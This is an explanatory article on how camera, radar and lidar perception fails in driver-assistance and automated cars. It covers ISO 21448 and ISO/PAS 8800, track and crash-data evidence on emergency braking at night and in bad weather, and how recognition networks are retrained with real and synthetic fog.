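# Reducing risk from faulty perception in driver assistance and automated driving

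## How perception fails and what can be done about it

Cars with driver assistance and cars that drive themselves act on a software model of where the lanes run, what is in them and how fast everything is moving. Software, much of it trained by machine learning, builds this model from the signals of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses). The model can be wrong even when every component works as designed. For example, glare from a low sun can obscure a camera's view, and a neural network can miss pedestrians in fog if its training data included few of them. Engineers call the absence of unreasonable risk from such weaknesses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is covered by standard 21448 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

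### From sensor signal to brakes

When a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, light from the pedestrian reaches the camera and becomes a grid of pixel values. Radar and lidar, if the car has them, send out pulses and time the echoes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) splits the software that processes this data into two layers. Low-level perception picks out edges, textures and basic shapes, and high-level perception assembles these into objects and a scene. The output is a detection, typically a box with a label ("pedestrian") and a confidence score. The software usually drops detections that score below a threshold. A tracker links the detections from successive frames into one moving object and estimates its speed and direction. The planner then predicts whether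 the pedestrian's path will cross the car's and, if so, triggers the brakes.

Detecting a pedestrian late can cause a crash, even if the perception chain does not fail outright. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph starts braking half a second after the first reliable detection and slows at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 22 metres to stop. If it first detects the pedestrian at 40 metres, it stops about 18 metres short. If glare delays detection until the pedestrian is 15 metres away, the car is still doing about 20 mph when it reaches them.

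Low sun degrades the camera image. Direct light saturates part of it, and light scattered inside the lens washes out the rest, so the detection score for a real pedestrian falls below the threshold. The sun can cause glare even when it is outside the picture. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025), which deals with a fixed camera watching the area behind a reversing truck, notes that glare is often worst when the sun is near or just outside the field of view.

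Fog obscures distant objects more than near ones because each extra metre of it scatters more light. Bad weather generally makes camera images noisy and low in contrast and lidar returns sparse and unstable, according to the literature summary in *ObsDriveBench* (2026); radar holds up better but gives only coarse geometry. In the experiments of *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), fog density and the height of the sun affected object detection more than any other weather parameter. The paper also includes a case study, unrelated to weather, of a partly hidden stop sign. The average probability that a group of models gave to the sign stayed at or near zero over a substantial stretch of the approach, so a car travelling at 30 mph would again risk braking late.

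Mud or ice on a lens covers the same patch of every frame. A pedestrian who walks behind the patch disappears from the image, and if the gap lasts long enough, the tracker deletes the pedestrian's track. Trackers can bridge short gaps by assuming that an object keeps moving as before, but this does not always fix flickering detections. *PaniCar* (2025) ran four object detectors on footage of flashing emergency-vehicle lights recorded by commercial driver-assistance cameras. The lights disrupted detection, and adding trackers did not solve the problem.

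Later stages of perception can also fail. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) gives the example of an algorithm that classifies a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian and then rejects the object because it is moving too fast for a pedestrian, even though the sensor and detector both worked correctly. In another of its examples, a vision system mistakes a trick painting of a child running into the road, meant to slow human drivers, for a real child. Such errors are worse when the system reports them with high confidence, because designers can have the software ignore low-confidence values.

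### Driving levels and the operational design domain

The consequences of missing a pedestrian depend on who else is watching the road. The current standard (ISO, 2022) uses the six levels of driving automation from SAE J3016, a taxonomy by the engineering body SAE International.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who steps in when something goes wrong |
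|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The human | The human | The human |
| 1, driver assistance | The human and the car together | The human | The human |
| 2, partial automation | The car | The human | The human |
| 3, conditional automation | The car | The car | A human on call |
| 4, high automation | The car | The car | The car |
| 5, full automation | The car | The car | The car |

Driver assistance, in the broad sense, covers levels 1 and 2. The human's role changes between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the human must watch throughout and compensate for every missed detection. At level 3, the human may do something else and needs time to take over again, so the system must manage alone until then. At level 4, no human has to take over.

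ISO defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". These can be places, times of day or weather, and they also include the state of the car itself, such as its speed and what its sensors can currently detect. Systems at levels 1 to 4 all have such limits, and level 5 differs from level 4 only in having none. A motorway assistant's ODD might be divided roads with clear lane markings and no heavy rain.

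### Failure without a fault

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, meaning the risk from malfunctions such as a short circuit, a corrupted memory cell or a software bug. It is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if everything worked as specified. ISO 21448 covers the cases where that assumption is false.

Its vocabulary describes a chain of causes. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as the range of a sensor or the accuracy of a classifier. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the developers' requirements, such as an uncommon road sign they left out. Either can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance on the road, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the classifier's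 poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that made the sign look like a vehicle.

Harm usually requires more than one such event. ISO describes a level 2 highway assistant with a cabin camera that checks whether the driver is attentive. One triggering condition makes the car compute a wrong path while the driver is not looking, and a second stops the camera from detecting the driver's inattention. Preventing any one of these three failures would probably prevent harm, so measures against faulty perception need not all act on perception.

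Applying the two standards can lead to different verdicts on the same function. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, analysed a constructed case involving a hands-off level 2 feature meant only for motorways. The car is on a similar road beside a motorway, the software places it on the motorway, and the driver accepts the offer to let go of the wheel. ISO 26262 rates an event by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability. Abbaspour and colleagues rated this event as severe injuries, low exposure and "normally controllable", a combination that falls below the lowest safety-integrity class and so requires only ordinary quality management. The SOTIF screening does not rate exposure. Because severity and controllability were both above zero, the developers had to assess the remaining risk, which Abbaspour and colleagues assumed would be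 too high but did not measure. The case shows how a perception module can pass a functional-safety review with almost no scrutiny.

### Clause 8 and its four groups of measures

The phrase "avoid, reduce, or mitigate" comes from clause 8 of the 2019 text, ISO/PAS 21448 (a PAS, or publicly available specification, can be issued by ISO ahead of a full standard). The clause applies when analysis has found a "triggering event" (the 2019 term) that could lead to credible harm and that the developers cannot justify accepting. They must then identify measures against the risk and estimate how each would affect the function itself. ISO suggests four groups of measures, but only the objectives are binding.

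System improvement comes first, and ISO says it aims to avoid or reduce risk. It includes better sensors, a different mounting position for them, a second kind of sensor, better recognition algorithms and more capable brakes or steering. It also includes software that detects when something is disturbing a sensor or the car is leaving its ODD, then starts a warning and a planned reduction of the function.

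Functional restriction reduces and mitigates risk by limiting what a function does, without changing how well it works. ISO's examples are increasingly restrictive. When lane keeping cannot clearly detect the lane, it gives weaker support to avoid steering wrongly. When reflected light from the afternoon sun blinds the camera, the car continues on radar and its other sensors, but the software is not allowed to brake or steer as strongly as before. When a snowstorm blinds every sensor, the system asks the driver to take over.

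That last example belongs to the third group, handing over authority to the driver. ISO does not tie this group to one of the three verbs. It describes the purpose as making the critical situation more controllable, which in practice is mostly mitigation, because perception has failed and the driver has to deal with the consequences. The driver must be able to manage the transition, and the transition must not add risk of its own. This condition is important because a driver who has been relying on the system may be slow to respond.

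The fourth group of measures counters foreseeable misuse, again to reduce or mitigate risk. Misuse here means predictable human behaviour that the maker did not intend, such as using a motorway function in town or falling asleep while using a level 2 system. The standard does not cover deliberate tampering. The suggested remedies range from a clearer user manual to a warning when the driver lets go of the steering wheel.

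ISO left the three verbs undefined, and the groups overlap, so assigning each measure to a single aim is a mistake. Detecting a blinded camera counts as a system improvement, but it helps only if a restriction or handover follows. Detection may avoid the dangerous behaviour altogether if the car slows down early enough, but late detection only makes the crash less severe.

### Current editions, and what ISO/PAS 8800 adds

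ISO has withdrawn the 2019 specification. Its replacement, ISO 21448:2022, keeps the four groups under slightly different headings: system modification, functional restrictions, handing over authority and addressing reasonably foreseeable misuse. The 2019 text concentrated on emergency braking and levels 1 and 2, while the 2022 edition covers levels 1 to 5 and adds a clause on monitoring cars after sale. As of December 2026, a second edition is still in preparation, and its working draft entered study on 3 July 2026.

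Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, name two typical weaknesses of machine learning: a trained model may react unpredictably to events unlike its training data, and it may treat nearly identical inputs differently. The scope of the 2022 standard includes such weaknesses, but *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) points out that the standard never explicitly mentions deep neural networks, the models behind most current perception.

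*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to fill part of the gap. It adds a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements for them, and a life cycle for datasets, so that a requirement about pedestrians at night leads to a requirement about night-time training images. It also covers testing, retraining and renewed approval once cars are on the road. ISO judged it impossible to list detailed technical requirements, given the range of uses and the speed at which the technology changes, so it asks instead for a safety argument specific to each project.

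*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 relies on somebody having already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and that nobody has done this for level 3 systems. The objection looks right, since ISO excludes hazard and risk analysis from the document's scope, which leaves this difficult step to others. A successor series is at an early stage. ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements, as a project on 7 October 2026.

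### Why each measure starts the work again

A measure changes the function and may make it dangerous in new ways, so ISO arranges the work as a loop. Developers write the specification, identify hazards, look for the conditions that trigger them, choose measures, and add those measures to the specification before analysing and testing again. They aim to shrink the set of scenarios known to be hazardous, and they use tests and road driving to look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet.

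ISO works through the loop for a radar-based emergency brake. The hazard is that the car brakes for no reason in heavy traffic and is hit from behind. Manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans can all return an echo that resembles an obstacle's. In the example, the team limits how hard or how long the system may brake and adds the limit to the specification. This makes false alarms less harmful but no less frequent, and it may also weaken braking when the obstacle is real. The team then tests the known triggers on a track, in simulation or on long drives. It eliminates all of them but one, a moving drinks can, which it accepts on the assumption that drivers will very rarely meet one.

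Developers retest the parts they changed and any other parts that depend on them. If a trigger produced dangerous behaviour in testing, they test every later release against it, unless they can justify a smaller scope.

Abbaspour and colleagues give illustrative figures for the loop. They propose that the software that decides whether the car is inside its ODD should classify correctly at least 99% of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours of driving. If its confidence drops below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow within 100 milliseconds. They compare test results with a target for the whole function, for example one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per thousand kilometres, a thousand times the target rate, so to meet the target, at most one in a thousand of those errors could lead to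 an undesired event. If too many do, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest raising the confidence threshold to 0.85 and testing again. A higher threshold will also cause more false alarms, each of which alerts the driver and slows the car in motorway traffic. The next round of hazard analysis has to cover that risk.

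## Better sensors

Low sun, fog and dirt weaken the signal before software processes it, so some perception failures need a hardware fix: a more capable sensor, a better mounting position, or a second sensor that works on a different physical principle.

### What each sensor measures

A camera measures the light arriving from each direction. It records colour, texture and writing, which no other car sensor does well, but software has to infer distance from apparent size, motion or the difference between two views. A camera also depends on light from elsewhere, which on an unlit road at night comes from the headlights. Their light spreads as it travels, so a pedestrian at 60 metres receives about a quarter as much as one at 30 metres. Low beams lose even more with distance because they point downward to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers.

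Radar sends out radio waves, in most cars about 4 millimetres long, and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. It works in the dark, and fog droplets are too small to scatter such long waves much. Rain weakens the signal a little more. A downpour of 25 millimetres an hour reduces it by roughly 10 decibels per kilometre, or 2 decibels on the round trip to an object 100 metres away. About a third of the power is lost, but this shortens the radar's range by only about a tenth, because echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance.

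Radar is poor at measuring direction. The smallest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, this is about 2 degrees, which spans 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres, slightly more than the width of a motorway lane. A radar of that size may be unable to tell a car stopped in the lane from one parked beside it. Many older car radars also do not measure height, so a bridge can look like a stopped lorry. Newer "4D" radars measure height as well as distance, direction and speed.

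Lidar builds a precise three-dimensional outline by timing many laser echoes (one from 100 metres away returns after 0.67 microseconds). It works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but fog weakens its signal. Near-infrared laser light scatters in fog much as visible light does, and the pulse has to cross the fog twice. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which 5% of light gets through. When visibility is 50 metres, an object at that distance keeps about 5% of its contrast in a camera image. The lidar pulse drops to 5% on the way out and to 5% of that on the way back, leaving an echo with one four-hundredth of its strength in clear air. A good lidar has enough spare signal that it may still detect a bright object, but it is likely to miss a pedestrian in dark clothing.

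Thermal cameras record the heat radiation that objects emit, at wavelengths around 10 micrometres. They can show a person against a cold road at night without any lamp, and oncoming headlights do not dazzle them. The contrast shrinks on a hot day, when the road is about as warm as skin. Ordinary glass blocks these wavelengths, so the camera cannot sit behind the windscreen, where the wipers would keep its view clear.

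| Condition | Camera | Radar | Lidar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Relies on headlights and street lamps | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Low sun | Saturated and washed-out areas | No effect | Some added noise | Little effect unless the sun is in view |
| Heavy rain | Drops on the glass blur the image | Slightly shorter range | Weaker echoes, and false ones from drops | Less contrast on wet, evenly cooled surfaces |
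| Dense fog | Distant objects vanish | Little effect | Distant objects vanish, with false echoes near the car | Some gain over a camera in thin fog, little in thick fog |
| Falling snow | Flakes hide objects and cover lane markings | Little effect | False echoes from flakes | Flakes hide objects |
| Dirt or ice on the sensor | Hides part or all of the view | Thin dirt matters little, but wet snow can block the signal | Weakens or blocks part of the view | Hides part or all of the view |

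### More capable cameras

Developers can use an imager with a higher dynamic range to counter glare. Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest detail in one picture. A single exposure covers a ratio of a few thousand to one. A scene with a low sun beside a pedestrian in shadow exceeds that, so the pedestrian ends up in a patch of solid white or black. High-dynamic-range imagers combine long and short exposures and can reach about a million to one. They cannot remove light that scatters inside the lens, because it lands on the same pixels as the light from the pedestrian. Lens coatings, hoods and clean glass reduce this scattered light.

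Cameras need high sensitivity to detect pedestrians in the dark. If the light on a pedestrian falls with the square of distance, an imager needs four times the sensitivity to get the same signal per pixel at twice the range. More pixels also help, up to a point. A camera with 1,280 pixels across a 120-degree view has about three pixels across a pedestrian half a metre wide at 100 metres, while one with 3,840 has about nine. But smaller pixels on a chip of the same size each collect less light, so the higher resolution that helps by day can make the image noisier at night. Better headlights avoid this trade-off, and the night tests below suggest that they matter as much as the imager.

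### Position and cleaning

Moving a camera 2 metres forward, from the windscreen to the grille, lets it see around a parked van 0.15 seconds sooner at 30 mph. But there it has no wipers or windscreen heater to keep it clear, and it is exposed to spray from the car ahead. Cameras at the sides and rear, and lidars on the roof, have the same problem, so developers fit them with water nozzles, air jets or heated covers. Radar usually sits behind the plastic bumper, which its signal passes through easily unless wet snow has packed onto the bumper.

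Dirt seems to cause few problems for a camera mounted behind the windscreen. *Rained Out* summarises track tests in 2021 by AAA, the American motoring association, in which engineers stamped windscreens with a mixture of insects, dirt and water. They noted only minor differences, none of which harmed emergency braking or lane keeping. The result does not apply to a camera with an exposed lens, which a blob of mud a few millimetres across can cover completely.

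Cleaning also takes time and fluid, and it removes only what is on the sensor, so it doesn't help with fog or glare from a low sun.

### A second kind of sensor

Combining different kinds of sensors can reduce the number of pedestrians a car misses. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and a radar misses 1 in 10. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian, and their misses are independent, it fails to react to only 1 in 1,000. If fog made the camera miss half of all pedestrians but didn't affect the radar, the pair would miss 1 in 20.

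False alarms, by contrast, increase when a car brakes for either sensor. If each sensor produces one false alarm in 1,000 kilometres, the car will brake for nothing about twice as often as a car with one sensor. Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but raises the missed pedestrians to about 11 in 100, worse than either sensor alone. Fusion software is designed to avoid this trade-off by giving each sensor more or less weight according to conditions. If the misses are not independent, as in a snowstorm that affects all the sensors at once, the second sensor helps less than calculated.

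*RAF* (2026) used recorded drives to compare detection networks with different sets of sensors. It scored them by average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding more objects with fewer false detections. In adverse weather, adding lidar to a camera-and-radar network called CRN raised its score for locating objects on a map of the surroundings from 41.5 to 66.4. Some of that gain may reflect CRN's limited use of the radar data, since the network cannot use height and the researchers had to discard it from the 4D radar data.

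Adding a camera to networks that already had lidar and radar consistently improved them in normal weather, but the results were mixed in bad weather. In one version of the L4DR network, the camera lowered the map score in two of seven weather conditions and the score for full three-dimensional boxes in five. *RAF* attributes this to images partly hidden by rain or snow, which acted as noise. Its method, which weighs sensors by their estimated reliability, made the networks less vulnerable to this problem.

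*SAMFusion* (2025) added a less common sensor, a gated near-infrared camera, to a colour camera, lidar and radar. A gated camera sends out a flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back, which keeps out most of the light reflected by fog closer to the car. For pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away, the system scored more than 17 points above the previous best method in dense fog and almost 16 points above it in heavy snow. These gains are large, and detecting a pedestrian at that distance leaves time to brake. But *SAMFusion* also introduced new fusion software, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the extra camera.

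### Emergency braking on the test track

Average precision counts boxes on recorded data. Track tests show whether a production car stops, although they rarely show which component made the difference.

In 2021, AAA drove cars towards a stopped vehicle in simulated moderate to heavy rain. The cars hit the vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. With lane keeping switched on, cars strayed over the lane markings 69% of the time. ABC News (2021) reported that the rain came from a nozzle above the windscreen, fed by a tank on the car. This setup closely imitates water on the glass in front of a camera, but it leaves out rain between the car and the obstacle, the wet road and spray from other traffic, so real storms could be worse.

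Darkness has received more attention because about 77% of pedestrian traffic deaths in the United States in 2023 happened at night, according to AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its first night ratings in 2022. Only four models earned the top rating, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*. Most of the lower-rated cars performed poorly with low beams. Those that received no credit barely slowed or did not slow at all in several scenarios, even with high beams. Eight of the 12 vehicles in the two lowest night categories had earned one of the two highest ratings in daylight, as Fortune (2022) reported. Because these cars had the same brakes in both tests, the difference points to perception as the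 cause.

AAA's 2025 study repeated a 2019 test with newer versions of the same four car models. Each car drove at 25 mph on low beams along an unlit track while an adult dummy in ordinary clothing crossed its path at walking pace. In 2019 the cars hit the dummy in all 16 runs and gave no warning. In 2025 they avoided it in 12 of 20. The Toyota Camry avoided it in all five of its runs, the Tesla Model 3 in four, the Honda Accord in two and the Chevrolet Malibu in one.

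By day, the Accord began to brake automatically about 11 to 12 metres from the dummy, but at night it did so at 6 to 10 metres in three runs and did not react in the other two. Full braking from 25 mph takes a little over 6 metres, and in the run where the Accord braked at 5.9 metres, it hit the dummy at 11 mph. The Camry braked at 12 metres or more in both conditions, so at least one car on sale had no measurable loss of range in the dark at this speed.

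The Model 3 warned the driver early, about 25 metres away on average, but braked at only 3.2 metres. The recorded times to collision imply that it had slowed to about 19 mph by then. AAA's test drivers released the accelerator within half a second of the warning, which usually slows an electric car noticeably. The result might have been worse if the driver had ignored the warning.

AAA also tested the dummy in the fluorescent, reflective clothing that road workers wear. The clothing did not worsen the results by day. At night the Accord did not react in any run, although it had reacted in three of five runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothing. The Camry still avoided every collision, and the Malibu avoided the dummy in its first two runs, whereas it had hit the dummy in the first two runs with ordinary clothing. An earlier study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation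 of IIHS, also found that some systems recognised people in high-visibility clothing less well. Reflecting more light therefore does not guarantee that a pedestrian is detected. A likely explanation is that bright strips on a dark background do not resemble the pedestrians in the training images, in which case a better imager would not solve the problem.

These percentages come from five runs per condition and one car per model, so they are weak evidence about the whole market. They do show that night detection can improve greatly within six years and that it still differs widely between models.

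### Crashes on the road

The largest field studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), pool data. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (PARTS, January 2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

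PARTS did not know how far each car had driven, so as a stand-in it used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which the struck car's own emergency braking should not influence. Cars with automatic emergency braking had struck another vehicle from behind 115,248 times and been struck from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. The ratio for cars without it was 0.76, so the raw reduction was 58%. After adjusting for driver, road, weather and model year, PARTS estimated a 49% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%.

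For crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, the same division gives a raw reduction of about 26%, but the adjusted estimate is 9%, with an interval of 3% to 14%. The adjustment removes most of the effect, so this result depends far more on the statistical model than the result for rear-end crashes does.

Emergency braking prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes in darkness, in bad weather and on wet roads. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) found the same pattern for crashes with moderate or worse injuries, which emergency braking reduced by 55% overall. Emergency braking reduced crashes with fatal or serious injuries by 42% overall. According to the report's main text, no condition clearly changed this effect, but according to an appendix, darkness weakened it.

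The weather result is weak evidence about sensors, because wet roads lengthen stopping distances even if perception is perfect. Darkness does not affect braking, so the night result points more strongly to perception. However, speeding and drunk driving are also more common at night and could explain part of the result.

Neither report found that the benefit for pedestrians depended on lighting. PARTS had only about 4,200 pedestrian crashes involving equipped cars and warns that it may have missed a real difference. An earlier study, covered by Streetsblog USA (2022), found that automatic braking for pedestrians did not work on dark streets, where about a third of pedestrian deaths occur. Given that study and the track tests, the braking probably does work less well at night, at least in the older cars that dominate crash records.

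### What US law requires at night

The final US rule on emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, issued in May 2024, sets performance requirements for almost all new cars and light trucks. NHTSA's proposal for the rule listed the performance of pedestrian braking in darkness among its key findings. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

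Carmakers do not have to comply yet. In November 2024, NHTSA granted parts of several petitions for reconsideration but left the rule largely unchanged (NHTSA, 2024), and the main industry association went to court in January 2025. Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to 1 September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, as Jacob (2026) explains in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*. Some coverage, such as Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, incorrectly presents the extension as settled.

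NHTSA bases the delay partly on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. It fears that carmakers could not certify some vehicles and so could not sell them. Safety advocates call the extension unnecessary. The Camry's results partly support them, because they show that an ordinary family car can already avoid a pedestrian at night at 25 mph. But they don't show whether a whole fleet can meet the rule at much higher speeds, where the car has to detect the pedestrian from several times further away.

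### Cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras for driving, while most other developers of automated driving combine cameras with radar, lidar or both. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" (Electrek, May 2021).

The argument has some merit. When a radar reports a stationary object and the camera shows an empty road, the software has to choose between them. If it follows the radar, the car may brake hard for a bridge, but if it always follows the camera, the radar contributes nothing. Such false alarms are hazardous. Land Line reports that NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks that braked without an obstacle, some of them to a complete stop in the traffic lane. *RAF*'s results also support the claim that an extra sensor can make detection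 worse, although in that case the extra sensor was the camera. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's other argument, that cameras and neural networks should be enough because humans drive with eyes and a brain.

The opposing argument is that software cannot recover the information lost when glare saturates a camera's pixels or fog removes contrast, whereas radar still receives an echo. Human drivers manage with their eyes, but they also crash in fog and glare, even though they can lower a visor, move their heads or slow down. The ambiguity that Musk describes was also worst with older radars, which could not measure height and resolved direction poorly. A 4D radar reports fewer bridges as obstacles, and when software detects that the camera image is poor, there is a reason to rely on the radar at that moment.

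Little of the evidence compares cars that differ only in their sensors. AAA's 2019 Model 3, which had radar, hit the dummy in every run, and the 2025 car, which had no radar, avoided it in four of five, but the cameras and software also changed over those six years. PARTS could not separate cars with only a camera from cars with a camera and radar, and Tesla is not a member.

IIHS came closer in 2021, when it tested the Model 3 from before and after Tesla removed radar. Electrek (2021) reported in June that both versions earned "superior" for avoiding vehicles and "advanced" for avoiding pedestrians. The Model Y regained its safety award later that year after it also earned a "superior" rating, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Model Y Regains Top IIHS Top Safety Pick + Status* (2021). These ratings show that removing radar did not ruin emergency braking, but they are too coarse to reveal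 smaller differences, and they predate the institute's night test. The current car has the highest rating in both categories, according to IIHS's *2026 Tesla Model 3*, but there is no longer a version with radar to compare it with.

Harrington and Nagarajan (2025) made the closest comparison in *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates*. They ran 148 tests with five cars from model years 2018 to 2020, first with software that used radar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors, and later with software that used only the cameras. The cars approached stationary vehicles and vehicle-shaped targets at 35 to 80 mph, by day and at night. Collision warnings were consistent across all software versions, and peak braking exceeded 1 g where the automatic brakes engaged. This counts in Tesla's favour, since the cars kept the same cameras and brakes. But the new software also detected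 objects by a different method, which may have made up for the loss of radar, and the tests did not vary the weather or include pedestrians.

The dispute is mainly about bad weather, where there is the least direct evidence. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in which Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving did not detect in time that glare, fog or dust had impaired its view. Radar would probably have detected the vehicle ahead in some of these crashes, because fog and dust have little effect on it. Researchers would need to test the same cars in the same weather with and without radar to establish how many of the nine crashes it would have prevented and how many false alarms it would have added over the same mileage.

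## Better recognition software and training data

Developers can send new recognition software to cars already on the road, whereas new sensors mostly come with new cars. An update may let a network recognise a pedestrian in fog from a faint outline that the previous version missed. But a change that improves recognition in one kind of scene can make it worse in another, so developers have to spend much of their effort checking updates.

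### From a known weakness to a new release

When a car's camera software misses pedestrians in fog, its developers start by finding scenes where it fails. They search recorded drives for moments when the driver braked but the software reported nothing, when radar tracked an object that the camera software did not, or when the software detected an object in one frame but lost it in the next. People then label what was there. The developers sort these failures by distance, light and type of object to see, for instance, whether most misses happen beyond 40 metres.

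Next the developers collect or simulate more scenes of the same kind and retrain the network, adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors on the labelled images. They usually mix the new scenes with the old ones, because a network trained only on fog tends to get worse in clear weather. They also keep some foggy drives out of the training data and use them for the test. They must hold out whole drives because neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a network could pass the test by memorising a training frame next to the test frame.

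Finally, they run the old and new versions on the same scenes, including the foggy drives kept for testing and the regression test, a fixed set of scenes that earlier releases handled. Comparing results scene by scene is safer than comparing averages, because the average can stay the same even if the new version misses pedestrians that the old one detected.

Even a small loss of accuracy in clear weather matters, because most driving happens in those conditions. For example, an update might cut the share of pedestrians missed in fog from 30% to 15% but raise the share missed in clear weather from 2.0% to 2.2%. If 1 pedestrian in 100 appears in fog, the old version misses about 228 of every 10,000 pedestrians (30 in fog and 198 in clear weather) and the new one misses about 233. The developers might still release the update if the misses in fog were more dangerous, but they would need a test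 set with many thousands of clear-weather pedestrians to detect the loss.

### Real bad-weather data

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how well detectors work in bad weather and at night when their training data includes neither. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the American dataset BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a European dataset of fog, rain, snow and night. Average precision fell by 50% to 63% at night, 19% to 35% in rain and 16% to 24% in snow. The detector with the best clear-weather score found 55% of pedestrians by day and 36% at night.

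Scores fell by at most 3% in fog, which is surprising because fog hides distant objects. Differences between the scenes may explain this. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports that a detector trained on real ACDC images from all conditions scored 53 in fog but only 32 in clear weather. Fog cannot make objects easier to see, so ACDC's foggy scenes probably contain easier objects, such as nearer cars. Comparing scores across weather conditions therefore partly measures differences between scenes. Testing two versions of the software on the same images avoids this problem.

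The same detector scored 26 at night, even though its training data included real night images. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* treats training with such real images as the upper bound for what simulated weather could achieve.

### Synthetic fog and rain

Real foggy images are scarce because fog is rare and streets are emptier in it. Simulated fog is much cheaper, since developers can add it to clear images and reuse the labels. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use the standard optical formula for each pixel:

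I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

J is the pixel's value in the clear image, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object, β is the density of the fog and t is the share of the original light that gets through. Visibility is about 3/β, so fog with 150 metres of visibility has a β of 0.02 per metre. In that fog, a pedestrian's contrast falls to 37% of its original value at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres. A separate network estimates d from the image.

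Mohamed and Huang trained one copy of a detector on about 270,000 clear daytime images from the Waymo Open Dataset, published by the robotaxi company Waymo. They trained another copy on the same images with fog added, at five visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. The table gives the average precision of each copy.

| Test images | Trained on clear images | Trained on synthetic fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 33.5 | 30.8 |
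| Synthetic fog | 24.9 | 31.2 |
| Real fog | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Training on synthetic fog improved the score on synthetic fog by a quarter, but it lowered the score in clear weather by 8% and did not help in real fog. Tests on the simulated images alone would have shown only the improvement.

Both scores on real fog are very low, probably in large part because those images came from another dataset, with different cameras and roads. When Mohamed and Huang trained a detector on about 800 real foggy images from that dataset, it scored 25.5 on other drives from the same source. Some of this improvement must come from training on images from the same camera and region, so it overstates the benefit of real fog alone.

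They also trained on synthetic fog and then real fog. With the default learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), the synthetic stage lowered the final score slightly. With a rate ten times higher, the score rose to 26.1, or to 26.7 with images from an older fog simulator. They compared learning rates on the test images, so even this gain of about one point is probably overstated.

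Fog that looked more realistic did not necessarily improve training. In a blind comparison, 22 people preferred the new simulator's images to the older one's 93% of the time, but the detector performed at least as well when trained on the older simulator's images.

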